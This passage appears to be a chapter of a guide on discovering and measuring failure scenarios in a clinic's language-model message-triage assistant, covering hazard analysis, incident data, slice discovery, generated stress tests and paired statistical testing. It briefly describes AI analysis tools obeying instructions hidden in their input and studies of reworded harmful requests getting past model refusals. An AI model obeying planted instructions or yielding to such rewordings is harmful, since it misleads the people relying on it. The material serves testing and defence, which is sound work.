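STPA doesn't include a way to prioritize scenarios. In the podcast, Google's engineers explain that accurate probabilities are hard to get without many observations, so they consider how many ways a loss could happen and how much it would cost to prevent. They contrast this with MIT's original approach, meant for systems such as nuclear plants, which requires engineers to address every scenario. The clinic can also favor cheap fixes, but it shouldn't drop a scenario that could kill a patient just because the fix is expensive.

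### Language models as analysts

Both methods produce long tables, which a language model can fill quickly. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* tried this on an assistant that recommends walking trails, with GPT-4o suggesting entries and the researchers reviewing them. They identified 20 groups of people and organisations with an interest in the assistant, from hikers to local businesses, and 145 losses these groups might suffer. The model took a few minutes and less than two dollars to generate 1,159 hazards for those losses. It then merged the hazards into 50, with a person deciding how finely to divide them.

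The researchers say that they wouldn't have thought of many of the hazards themselves. One was that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. Either would be a serious event for a walking app, and a change in the weather could cause the second even if the user's request stayed the same.

The experiment shows that a model can produce a broad list of suggestions with almost no effort. It doesn't show that the list is complete or mostly useful, because nobody measured how many real hazards the model missed or how many of its suggestions could really happen. The drop from 1,159 to 50 suggests that most entries overlapped. Some of the 50 aren't hazards in the sense used here. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a feature the developers might add, not how anyone could get hurt. The researchers found that the analysis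 soon became unmanageable, and they designed safeguards for only three of the 50.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, 29 of them on FMEA and 10 on STPA. Models quickly produced useful suggestions, but they also missed rare hazards, repeated themselves and made assumptions without stating them. Teams most need help with rare hazards, since their own staff will think of the common ones. The results may also overstate the models' ability, because many researchers used published examples that could have been in the training data. An invented score looks the same in a table as a measured one, and the review warns against accepting a model's scores for severity, occurrence or detection without an expert's judgement.

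Few studies have measured how models compare with human analysts. In the HAZOP test by Lee and colleagues described earlier, older models did poorly when they worked alone. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a fairer test, in which experts analyse unpublished medical devices and researchers then check how much of the experts' work a model reproduces. They haven't yet run it.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, treat the AI tool that does the analysis as a system that can cause harm. The tool may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, write a requirement too vague to test, or keep no record of which prompt produced which entry. It can also follow instructions hidden in the system description, so changes in its own input can cause harm too. They applied STPA to such tools and derived 29 principles, 21 for the analysis a tool writes and 8 for the software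 around the model.

They then had the tool analyse its own design. With two strong Claude models, its analysis covered 18 of the 21 principles and all 8 of the others. With a weaker pair, it covered 12 and 3, which suggests the choice of model matters a great deal. But a program scored the analyses by searching for certain words, so a principle counted as covered if the text mentioned it, however poor the reasoning. The target list also came from the researchers' own analysis, so a hazard that both they and the tool missed wouldn't affect the scores.

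Their tool has an easily copied feature that stops the model from skipping uninteresting combinations. The software creates a blank entry for every controller, every order and each of the four ways an order can be unsafe, and the model has to fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. These entries don't reveal controllers missing from the diagram, so people still have to check the control structure first.

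The clinic's nurse and receptionist write their own tables before they see the models' tables, so that the models' suggestions don't narrow their thinking. The team then gives two different models the control structure and the blank entries, but not its event list. If neither model mentions the tight band or the cold foot, the team knows that the models' failure to mention another event is little reason to rule it out. A clinician reads every new suggestion and rewrites the plausible ones as candidate events. The team saves the prompts and the models' names with the results.

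## Finding events in incidents, logs and exploratory testing

The clinic's event list still depends on what staff, researchers and language models could suggest in advance. Other events become known only after they have happened somewhere, or when people experiment with the system.

### Published incidents

The nonprofit AI Incident Database collects reports of AI systems that hurt people or nearly did. It held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) used a random sample of 200 incidents from the database to study how harm comes about. Of these, 89 involved an AI failure, meaning an error, a malfunction, a loss of performance or a biased output. In other incidents, people misused or attacked a system, or had built it to do harm. Some harm came from human reviewers who missed a wrong output, and some from systems that worked as designed but did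 damage where they were used.

These counts don't show how common each kind of harm is, because the database relies on journalists, who prefer striking stories. A *self-care* label that delays treatment by two days will rarely make the news. But a team can search the database in an afternoon, and one report is enough to suggest an event.

Useful incidents may come from applications very different from the team's own. Arkansas began using an algorithm to calculate, from answers to a health questionnaire, how many hours of home care to provide to some people with disabilities. Many people lost much of their care although their health hadn't changed since the year before. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the software company found a fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. According to Hoffmann, the algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral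 palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme.

The clinic doesn't allocate hours of care, so its team has to describe the trigger more generally than "cerebral palsy in a care questionnaire". "The system makes mistakes about illness" is too general, because it would fit almost any event on the list. A useful description is "the system doesn't take proper account of a person's long-term condition that should affect the answer". The team then asks whether this could happen at the clinic.

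| Question | Arkansas | The clinic |
|---|---|---|
| What was the trigger? | A long-term condition | Many patients have one |
| What weakness did it expose? | The algorithm mishandled some conditions | The assistant receives the patient's age and medicines, but no diagnoses or past operations |
| Which check should have caught the error? | Complaints to the agency | The nurse's review at five o'clock |
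| What harm followed? | People lost care they needed | A patient could die of an infection |

In the resulting event, a man who had his spleen removed after a car crash years ago, and who takes no medicines, writes that he is hot and shivery. An infection can kill a person without a spleen within hours, so a fever needs urgent treatment. He doesn't mention the operation because he assumes the clinic knows. It is in his records, but the app doesn't send that part to the model, and the model labels his message *self-care*. The team had already listed messages that lack a deciding fact, but it had considered only facts that the patient alone knew.

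Public reports often leave out the details needed to define a trigger precisely. For example, Hoffmann's account doesn't explain what the algorithm did with a diagnosis of diabetes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database could file both under the same headings, but a team would need different tests for each.

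Ezell and colleagues suggest looking for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague request or a tool that doesn't respond. In a cognitive error, the agent misses an input, misinterprets it, chooses a bad action or carries out a good one badly. The term doesn't imply a humanlike mind. Most input changes are contextual factors. In one of their examples, a customer service agent usually looks up a customer's past orders, but limits on the number of requests sometimes block the lookup, and the agent then gives generic advice. An investigator who records only "poor advice" would miss the blocked lookup that triggered it.

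Ezell and colleagues propose the framework but don't test whether it helps investigators find more causes. Their advice on what to save is still useful, because investigators may otherwise have nothing to examine.

### The clinic's own records

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every part of a system, not just the model. For the clinic, this means the patient's original message, the text and records the model received, the label, what the app displayed, the times, and the versions of the model and the standing instructions. If the clinic saves only the original message, nobody can tell later that the app cut off the last line. The clinic can't rely on its supplier's copy either, because a complaint may arrive after two months, and in 2025 Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. These logs contain medical information, so the clinic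 has to restrict access and set a date for deleting them.

**Complaints** are easy to collect, but they come from patients who noticed something was wrong. Patients who recovered slowly at home may never learn that a visit would have helped, and patients who died can't report what happened. In Arkansas, people complained, but nobody traced their complaints to the error. At the clinic, someone has to open the log for each complaint and compare the input with the label.

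**Overrides** are cases in which staff change a label. The app can record them automatically, but staff override only the errors they notice and feel able to correct. Hoffmann describes a failure at ETS, an international testing organisation that ran an English test for immigrants to the UK. ETS used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for someone else, and over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, yet staff invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled visas and began deportations based on these results. Someone who judged the software by how often staff agreed with it would have thought it was right most of the time.

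Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the software too much and let its verdict influence their own. To check for this, the clinic's nurse labels 50 messages a month without seeing the assistant's labels.

**Near misses** are especially informative because the person who prevented the harm can explain what they noticed. They get onto the list only if staff have time to report them and don't fear blame. In an invented case, a man writes, "Please cancel all my appointments, I won't need them now. Thank you all for being so kind." The assistant labels the message *appointment*, which is right for a cancellation. The receptionist had spoken to him a week earlier and finds the wording odd, so she tells the nurse, who phones him and learns that he is planning to end his life. The analysts hadn't found this event with the earlier methods because they had always started from messages about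 symptoms.

### Searching for groups with many errors

Errors that look like isolated mistakes may all concern one small group of patients. Researchers call the search for such groups slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group of inputs for which the average penalty for errors exceeds the overall average by a set margin:

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | group] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + ε

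Here X is an input, f(X) is the system's answer, Y is the right answer and ε is the margin. In the simplest version, the penalty ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so both averages are error rates.

The members of a group must also have something recognisable in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a random collection of wrong answers has a high error rate but is unlikely to be coherent. *Domino* (2022) requires each group to match a concept that an expert in the field would know.

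The main drawback is the time spent labelling. The search needs examples with known right answers that developers haven't used for training. If the nurse spends a minute labelling each of 2,000 old messages, she needs about 33 hours. The advantage is that nobody has to guess beforehand which patients the assistant fails.

Some methods need more access than the clinic has. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups inputs according to how training examples influenced the model's answers, which requires the training data. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, group a language model's failures using only its inputs and outputs:

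1. **Collect the failures.** At the clinic, these are the messages with a wrong label.
2. **Describe each error.** A language model compares the output with the right answer and writes what went wrong. Without this step, the program would tend to group messages by topic, such as rashes, and not by type of mistake.
3. **Turn the text into numbers.** Another model converts each message and its error description into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar texts get similar lists.
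4. **Find clusters.** A program looks for places where many embeddings lie close together, and leaves isolated failures ungrouped.
5. **Choose examples.** For each cluster, the program selects a few typical failures. It also takes some from the cluster's edge and pairs each with the most similar input that the system answered correctly.
6. **Describe the cluster.** A language model reads the examples and writes what the failures have in common. The correct answers help it to see where the problem stops, so that its description isn't too broad.

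These steps use mostly failures, so they can't show that a group has a high error rate. The clinic has to add a seventh step, in which it counts all the messages that fit the description, including those the system got right, and applies the formula.

The team should also read the ungrouped failures, which made up 32% to 51% of all failures in tests on five models. The clusters depend somewhat on the program's settings, although Huang and colleagues describe them as stable. Of four models, the one with the least stable clusters had an average of 55%: two failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting shared one under 55% of the settings.

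Suppose that 80 of the clinic's 2,000 messages had a wrong label, an error rate of 4%, and the team sets the margin at 10 percentage points. The program finds a cluster of 30 messages from women who gave birth a few weeks ago and are writing about themselves. Nine of these messages, or 30%, had a wrong label, which is well above the 14% threshold. The nurse then searches for every message from a new mother and finds 150, of which 12 had a wrong label, an error rate of only 8%.

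*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that when a program finds a group on which a model does badly, the model often doesn't do badly on the complete group. The nurse rereads the failures and sees that most mention a headache or blurred vision, which can be signs of dangerously high blood pressure after a birth. The team therefore writes its candidate event about new mothers with these symptoms rather than new mothers in general.

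Chance can also produce a suspicious group. If a program split the 2,000 messages into 100 random groups of 20, about four groups would contain three or more errors, an error rate of at least 15%. The team needs fresh messages to confirm that a group's high error rate isn't due to chance.

### Exploratory testing by people

In exploratory testing, people use the system freely and decide what to try next based on what they have just seen. They can invent inputs that no log contains, but they need some guidance.

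*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provided such guidance with CheckList, and much later testing of language software builds on it. CheckList gives testers a list of abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and three types of test for each. One type is a simple case with a known answer. The other two change the input and check a rule the clinic already has, either that the output must stay the same or that it must move in a stated direction.

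To find out whether this helped, the researchers split 18 people into three groups of six and gave them two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing.

| What testers received | Abilities tested | Tests written | Bugs worth fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3.2 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| The list of abilities | 7.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| The list, and software that fills in templates | 7.8 | 13.5 | 6.2 |

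The list alone accounts for most of the improvement, so a clinic with no programmers could still benefit. The groups were small, though. The testers also rated the severity of the bugs they had found, but a new person who rated the same bugs reached nearly identical totals.

CheckList also helped find bugs in a product that people had already tested thoroughly. The Microsoft team responsible for a commercial program that detects positive and negative opinions used CheckList for about five hours and found many bugs they hadn't known about. Current models are far better than the ones in these experiments, but users can still write things that the developers never thought to test.

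**Whom to recruit.** The best evidence that testers' backgrounds matter comes from Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*. They asked 24 Americans without technical training, half progressive and half conservative, to find acceptable political statements that a filter for toxic comments wrongly flagged. Each tester did this once for their own side and once while pretending to belong to the other, in varying order. Six other people then judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their own side. They accepted statements from real members of their side twice as often as those from people pretending.

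This suggests that clinicians who imitate patients will also get some of it wrong. The experiment by Bean and colleagues described earlier also suggests this, because the doctors' scenarios were complete but many of the public's opening messages weren't. Neither study compared what doctors and patients found when testing the same system, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The clinic recruits a doctor and a pharmacist because they know which combinations of medicines and symptoms are dangerous, including some that a patient would never think to mention together. It also recruits parents of small children, carers, teenagers, older patients and people who speak English as a second language. They know what people write when they are frightened, embarrassed or in a hurry, but may not recognise a dangerous answer.

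Testers who find one failure can spend the whole session on variations of it. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), people tested an image classifier on one category of object for 20 minutes, and moved on to another topic once they had found ten failures in the current one. The clinic keeps the 20-minute limit but has testers move on after three failures. It gives each person a situation, such as "your child is ill at night", and asks them to write as they would at home, using invented details. They don't see the event list beforehand.

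**How to record finds.** Each record contains the exact message, the label the model gave, the label the tester expected and the reason. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a tool that arranges tests in a tree of topics, for example "sanitation work" under "profession", so that testers can see which topics have few tests. It also lets them answer "not sure" when judging an output. The clinic needs that option because patients often don't know the right label. A clinician decides those cases later and rates their severity.

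One of the parents, who is Black, writes that her son is breathing fast and his lips have gone grey. The assistant chooses *appointment*. When she changes "grey" to "blue", it chooses *emergency*. Low oxygen can make lips look grey in people with darker skin, and the nurse confirms that both messages describe an emergency. The clinicians had described the lips as blue in all their test messages.

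### Tests that a model generates

People write tests slowly, so Ribeiro and Lundberg's tool, AdaTest, has a language model write variations on existing tests. AdaTest runs them and shows a person the ones most likely to be failures. The person keeps the valid ones, which the model uses as examples for the next round. Ten people with a technical background found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. The 24 political testers found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they wrote every test themselves, although practice may explain part of that gain.

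The same loop, adapted to the clinic, runs as follows:

1. **Start with seeds.** A clinician writes messages and fixes the right label for each.
2. **Choose a seed** that has led to failures before, or one that the search has hardly tried.
3. **Generate variants.** A language model writes several new messages, either close to the seed or on a new topic, and proposes the right label for each.
4. **Remove invalid variants**, such as those that contradict themselves or have no clear right label.
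5. **Run the assistant** several times on each remaining variant.
6. **Compare** its labels with the right one.
7. **Add the failures to the seeds**, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
8. **Review.** A clinician reads the failures, discards the false ones and turns the rest into candidate events.

For step 2, Huang and colleagues' ProbeLLM gives each option a score and picks the highest:

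score(v) = p(v) + β √(log N(u) / N(v))

Here p(v) is the share of tests generated from option v that failed, N(v) is the number of tests generated from it, and N(u) is the number for its parent in the search tree. The second term is large for options that the search has rarely tried, and β sets its weight. Suppose 6 of 20 variants of one message failed and 0 of 2 variants of another failed. Two passes are too few to rule out the second message. With β at 0.5 and N(u) at 22, it scores 0.62 and the first scores 0.50, so the search tries the second message next.

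Huang and colleagues generated 100 tests from each of five public test sets and ran them on 12 models. In a further comparison, GPT-5.2 failed 29% of its tests and GPT-3.5 failed 75%. Because the search deliberately looks for failures, these figures measure how productive it was and don't estimate how often the models err in ordinary use. On four models, the search found 10 to 19 clusters of failures, compared with 2 to 6 from the public test sets alone.

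Some of the failures may be false finds. Human reviewers judged that 93.6% of the generated questions were answerable and that 93.6% had a correct reference answer. When the reference is wrong, the program marks a correct answer as a failure, so faulty tests can be overrepresented among the failures. If 6.4% of GPT-5.2's tests had a wrong reference and all of them counted as failures, they would account for more than a fifth of its 29% failure rate.

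The failure rate also varied with the model that wrote the tests, which is another reason for caution. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% of those written by Llama 3.3, an older and weaker model. Llama may have found more real weaknesses, but it may also have written more tests with wrong expected answers.

Other systems check their tests in more stages. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) checks that each variant preserves the quantities needed for the answer and, for most types of change, the meaning. About one in five variants failed these checks (1,200 of 5,673). *AdversaBench* (2026) sets the correct answer before any test runs. Three judges then vote on whether each response passes or fails, and a fourth settles disagreements. The clinic can use model judges to reduce the number of failures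 to review, but a clinician should check the correct label for every failure that remains.

**Cost.** With GPT-5.2 as the generator, each ProbeLLM test cost less than ten cents on average. If 29% of tests produce a failure, finding each failure costs about 35 cents at most. The clinician's time is far more expensive. If she spends two minutes on each failure, 500 tests at the same yield would take almost five hours of her time and less than $50 of computing.

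A search can also start to find failures that don't matter. One of GPT-5.2's clusters concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy that patients won't ask a clinic about. So the clinic tells the generator to write only messages that a patient might send, and the receptionist discards any that don't sound like a patient's.

Gradual variation is where the loop is most useful. In this invented run, the clinic sends each message ten times:

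| Message | Times labelled *self-care* |
|---|---|
| "It feels like an elephant is sitting on my chest and I'm sweating." | 0 |
| "Elephant sitting on my chest and I'm sweating, lol." | 2 |
| "Think I've adopted an elephant. It's sat on my chest and I'm sweating, lol." | 7 |

The seed passed every time, so a tester might have moved on. Two failures were enough for the loop to use the second message as a seed, and its variant failed most of the time. Earlier tests had covered patients who sounded unsure or upset, but not patients who joke.

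Many failures may remain when the loop stops finding new ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg used AdaTest to repair a model until new failures became hard to find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) then tested that model with a different tool and quickly found about five more kinds of failure for each concept they had worked on.

### Five new events for the clinic

| Candidate event | Wrong response and possible harm | Source |
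|---|---|---|
| A man without a spleen has a fever, and the app doesn't send the model his medical history | *Self-care*; he dies of an infection | The Arkansas incident |
| A man who plans to end his life politely cancels all his appointments | *Appointment*; the receptionist cancels them and nobody calls him | A near miss that the receptionist reported |
| A woman who gave birth three weeks ago has a headache and blurred vision | *Appointment*; she has a seizure at home | The search for groups with many errors |
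| A mother writes that her son is breathing fast and his lips are grey | *Appointment*; he stops breathing | A parent's exploratory testing |
| A man jokes about the pressure on his chest | *Self-care*; he has a heart attack at home | Generated tests |

The clinic can act on two of these before further testing. The app can send the nurse any request to cancel several appointments at once. It can also give the model each patient's diagnoses and past operations, but these new inputs can be missing, out of date or copied from someone else's record, so the team applies the guide words to them before enabling the change.

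## Testing whether an event happens, how often and how badly

The man who jokes about the elephant on his chest is on the event list because a few generated messages got the wrong label. A few failures are enough to propose an event, but before the clinic pays for a fix, it needs to know whether casual language causes missed emergencies, how many patients that would affect in a year, and what would happen to them.

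### Setting up a paired test

A paired test compares the assistant's labels for two versions of the same message, the original and one with a single change. Both versions describe the same patient, so a difficult case is equally difficult on both sides. The clinic's test of casual language has six steps:

1. **Collect originals.** The team takes real emergency messages, removes the names, and has clinicians confirm that each one needs *emergency*.
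2. **Make one change.** A writer turns each message into casual language and leaves the symptoms alone.
3. **Check the rule.** A clinician reads each pair before anyone runs it and confirms that both versions need the same label. If the casual version has lost the word "sweating", she rejects the pair.
4. **Add a control.** The writer also makes a neutral rewrite of some messages. Otherwise the team can't tell whether casual language matters or whether any rewriting would do the same. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a study of bias in models' decisions, used 20 random word substitutions per case for this purpose.
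5. **Run both versions several times in random order**, with the settings that patients get. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name. If all the originals ran on Monday and all the rewrites on Tuesday, an update on Monday night would look like sensitivity to wording.
6. **Read the flips.** People check every pair whose labels differ.

The last step, human review, can change the result a great deal. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) examined whether models change which requests they refuse when a server processes several requests at once. People reviewed 63 apparent changes and found that only 17 were genuine.

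### How often labels change by chance

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a medical agent's decisions vary between runs when nothing has changed. They ran the agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. In each run it made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move the patient to intensive care. Two runs of the same case gave different decisions 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, most of them small, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

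Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same in all ten runs, so the disagreement came from the other 21. A clinic that repeats only a few easy messages could wrongly conclude that its assistant is completely consistent.

Testers can often reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, three of four models on the researchers' own computer no longer gave conflicting answers to the same input, but a model accessed over the internet still did in 2.3% of comparisons. If patients use the normal setting, testers who use zero are testing a different system.

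Chance also makes flips hard to interpret. Let p be the probability that the original message gets *emergency*, and q the probability that the changed one does. If each version runs once, the probability of a flip is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets, halved, is the average rate at which two runs of the same version give different answers. The change adds only the square of its effect. Suppose the original gets *emergency* 90% of the time and the casual version 80%. The flip rate is then 26%, of which 25 points are chance, even though the number of missed emergencies has doubled. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, a flip rate no higher than chance is therefore not evidence that the change is harmless. The team also has to look at the direction of the flips.

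The number of repeats needed depends on what the team wants to know. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small Llama model refuses harmful requests. One run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs matched it for 95%. But each patient gets the result of a single run. If the correct label for a message is *emergency* and 14 of 20 runs give it, the majority is right, but three in ten patients who send that message still get the wrong label. The clinic therefore records the share of runs that went wrong.

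### Three measures

Let x₁ to xₙ be the original messages, T(xᵢ) the changed version of xᵢ, and f(x) the label the assistant gives message x. Let h(x) be 1 if that label is a harmful error, which here means that x describes an emergency but isn't labeled *emergency*, and 0 otherwise.

Flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(T(xᵢ))]

Change in harmful errors = (1/n) Σ [h(T(xᵢ)) − h(xᵢ)]

Worst result over k variants = (1/n) Σ maxⱼ h(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), for j = 1 to k

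The flip rate measures how often the input change alters a label, including flips that cancel out in an average. It counts corrected errors and new errors alike. The change in harmful errors separates the two and is used to estimate harm.

The worst result is the share of messages for which at least one of the k variants goes wrong. This measure is useful when attackers can try many wordings, and it also reveals messages that are safe in only one wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 ordinary rewrites of harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million attempts. For the worst of the 25 rewrites, they estimated that it would do so 28% of the time.

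This measure always rises as k grows, partly through chance. If every message had an independent 2% chance of a miss each time it was sent, ten variants would produce at least one miss for 18% of messages even if wording had no effect. The fair baseline is the original message sent ten times.

Testers need to decide in advance how to count unreadable replies, because the choice can change the measured rate. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a flip rate of 7.6% when pairs with an unreadable answer are excluded and 26.6% when they are counted as flips. The clinic reports unreadable replies separately because when a reply is unreadable, the app sends the message to the nurse.

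### Counting the missed emergencies

In this invented test, the clinic has 400 emergency messages and a casual rewrite of each. The table uses the first run of each version.

| | Casual version missed | Casual version caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original missed** | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| **Original caught** | 17 | 375 | 392 |
| **Total** | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The assistant misses 8 of the 400 originals (2%) and 20 of the 400 casual versions (5%). From original to casual version, 17 cases flip from caught to missed and 5 flip from missed to caught, so the flip rate is 22/400, or 5.5%. The rate of harmful errors rises by (17 − 5)/400, or 3 percentage points.

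Could chance explain the difference? McNemar's exact test answers this using only the 22 pairs in which the two versions had different results. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains why: a pair with the same result on both sides doesn't help to decide which side does better. If casual wording made no difference, each of the 22 pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5, in either direction, is:

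p = 2 × [C(22,0) + C(22,1) + … + C(22,5)] / 2²² = 2 × 35,443 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.017

Here C(22,i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of 22. Such a split would occur by chance about once in 60 tests, so the team has fairly good evidence that the casual versions do worse. The neutral rewrites then show whether casual language is responsible.

A team that tests many events will get some small p-values by chance. With 40 harmless changes and a threshold of 0.05, it should expect up to two false alarms. *When Names Change Verdicts*, which ran 330 tests, used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, under which a p-value must be smaller to pass when few of the others are small. If the clinic ran 20 tests, 0.017 would pass at the 5% level only if at least seven of the p-values were that small. A result that fails to pass doesn't rule out the event, since a small test can easily miss a real effect.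 For a possible heart attack, it is a reason to test another few hundred messages.

To estimate the yearly harm, the team needs to know how often patients write casually. Suppose the clinic receives 2,000 emergency messages a year, and the receptionist finds that 30% of a sample are casual. Then about 600 emergency messages a year are casual, and a miss rate 3 percentage points higher means 18 more missed emergencies a year than if those patients had written like the others. A 95% confidence interval for the 3 points runs from about 0.7 to 5.3, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 32 a year. The estimate could also be wrong for reasons the interval doesn't account for, for example if the writer's casual messages aren't much like those of patients.

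An overall accuracy score might not show any of this if, for example, the 400 emergencies belong to a test set of 8,000 messages and the casual rewrites reduce the errors on the other 7,600.

| | As written | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 8 | 20 |
| Other errors | 472 | 450 |
| Accuracy over 8,000 messages | 94.0% | 94.1% |

With casual language, accuracy rises slightly, but missed emergencies more than double. A supplier who reported only accuracy could honestly describe the assistant as unaffected by the change in language.

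### Events too rare to count

For some events the test finds no failures at all. Let p now be the true probability of failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact form for small medical trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the short form, known as the rule of three, for samples of more than 30. If the clinic sends 300 messages from new mothers with headaches and finds no wrong label, the failure rate is probably below 1%. If it gets 50 such messages a year, the clinic still can't rule out one failure every two years.

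Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a set of tests with no failures supports a lower failure rate. If 520 tests produce no failure, the odds shift towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of 14, but towards 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A set of ordinary size with no failures is therefore good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. A single reproducible failure proves that an event can happen, however rare it is.

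The bound also depends on the trials being independent, and variants of one message aren't. Suppose the 300 messages are 30 rewrites of each of ten originals. If the assistant always treats the rewrites of one original alike, the clinic really has ten trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. Usually the truth lies between the two. A common rough correction replaces n with:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

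Here m is the number of variants per original, and ρ runs from 0, if the variants' results are unrelated, to 1, if they are always the same. With 30 variants per original and ρ at 0.5, the 300 messages give as much information as about 19 independent ones, and the bound is about 14%. Similarly, sending one message 300 times gives a good estimate for that message but almost no information about others. The clinic would learn far more from 30 more originals than from 300 more variants of the ones it has.

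A team can estimate rare failures with fewer tests if it knows roughly where they occur. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small models on arithmetic problems made from templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures clustered on particular values. In one template, 82% of one model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. Their method first runs a modest number of tests, then repeatedly shifts the sampling towards values that have caused failures. It corrects for this deliberate bias by weighting each result:

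Estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(Zᵢ) × P(Zᵢ)/Q(Zᵢ)

Zᵢ is a test input, and f(Zᵢ) is now 1 if the model fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. P is how often the input occurs normally, and Q is how often the method samples it. For the same precision, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling in the best case and about 4 times fewer in a weaker one. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

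The clinic could apply the same idea to jokes. Suppose 1% of messages about chest pain contain a joke. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten joking messages. The team instead tests 500 joking messages and 500 ordinary ones, and the assistant misses 50 of the joking messages and none of the ordinary ones. Each joking message gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated overall failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%.

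That is a decent estimate of the failures that jokes cause, but not of all failures, because by the rule of three the ordinary messages could still fail up to 0.6% of the time. Oversampling helps only with weak spots that a person or program has already found. The clinic also has to estimate P by reading real messages, because patients' messages don't come from templates with known frequencies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models give runaway answers to prompts that a program had assembled. They warn that their probabilities are not frequencies in actual use.

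### What can make the figures wrong

**Unstable judges.** As described earlier, rigid scoring programs can make a model look more sensitive to input changes than it is, so many testers have a second model mark the answers. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested whether the verdicts depend on how the judge's instructions are worded. They wrote four paraphrases of the standard instructions for each of six types of judge, and human reviewers rated the paraphrases as largely equivalent. Five models then judged the same answers with every version.

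On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judges scored 0.89 when the instructions stayed the same. People who worked from the different versions of the instructions scored 0.80. Models given reworded instructions scored far lower, at 0.24 according to the paper's text or an average of 0.40 according to its main table. Rewording also changed which system looked best. When judges marked factual answers, systems changed rank in 43% of comparisons between two versions of the instructions, although in one set of conversations the ranking never changed.

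The figure of 0.89 comes from runs with almost no randomness. At a more usual temperature, the score for identical instructions was only 0.39, so chance alone can make a judge about as inconsistent as rewording them does.

Subasic and colleagues recommend asking the judge the same question in several wordings and keeping a verdict only if more than half of the wordings produce it. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42 to 0.63. Part of the gain may come from dropping difficult cases, since 41% of cases did not reach a majority on questions with more than two possible answers. A clinician should read those cases. The clinic can avoid most of the problem because there are only three possible labels, and a simple program can check whether the label given is correct. It needs a judge only to screen large numbers of rewrites.

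A writer's casual rewrites may be unrealistic, either tidier or sillier than what patients send. To check, the team can mix 50 rewrites with 50 real messages and ask the receptionist to pick out the rewrites. If she is right much more than half the time, the writer should try again.

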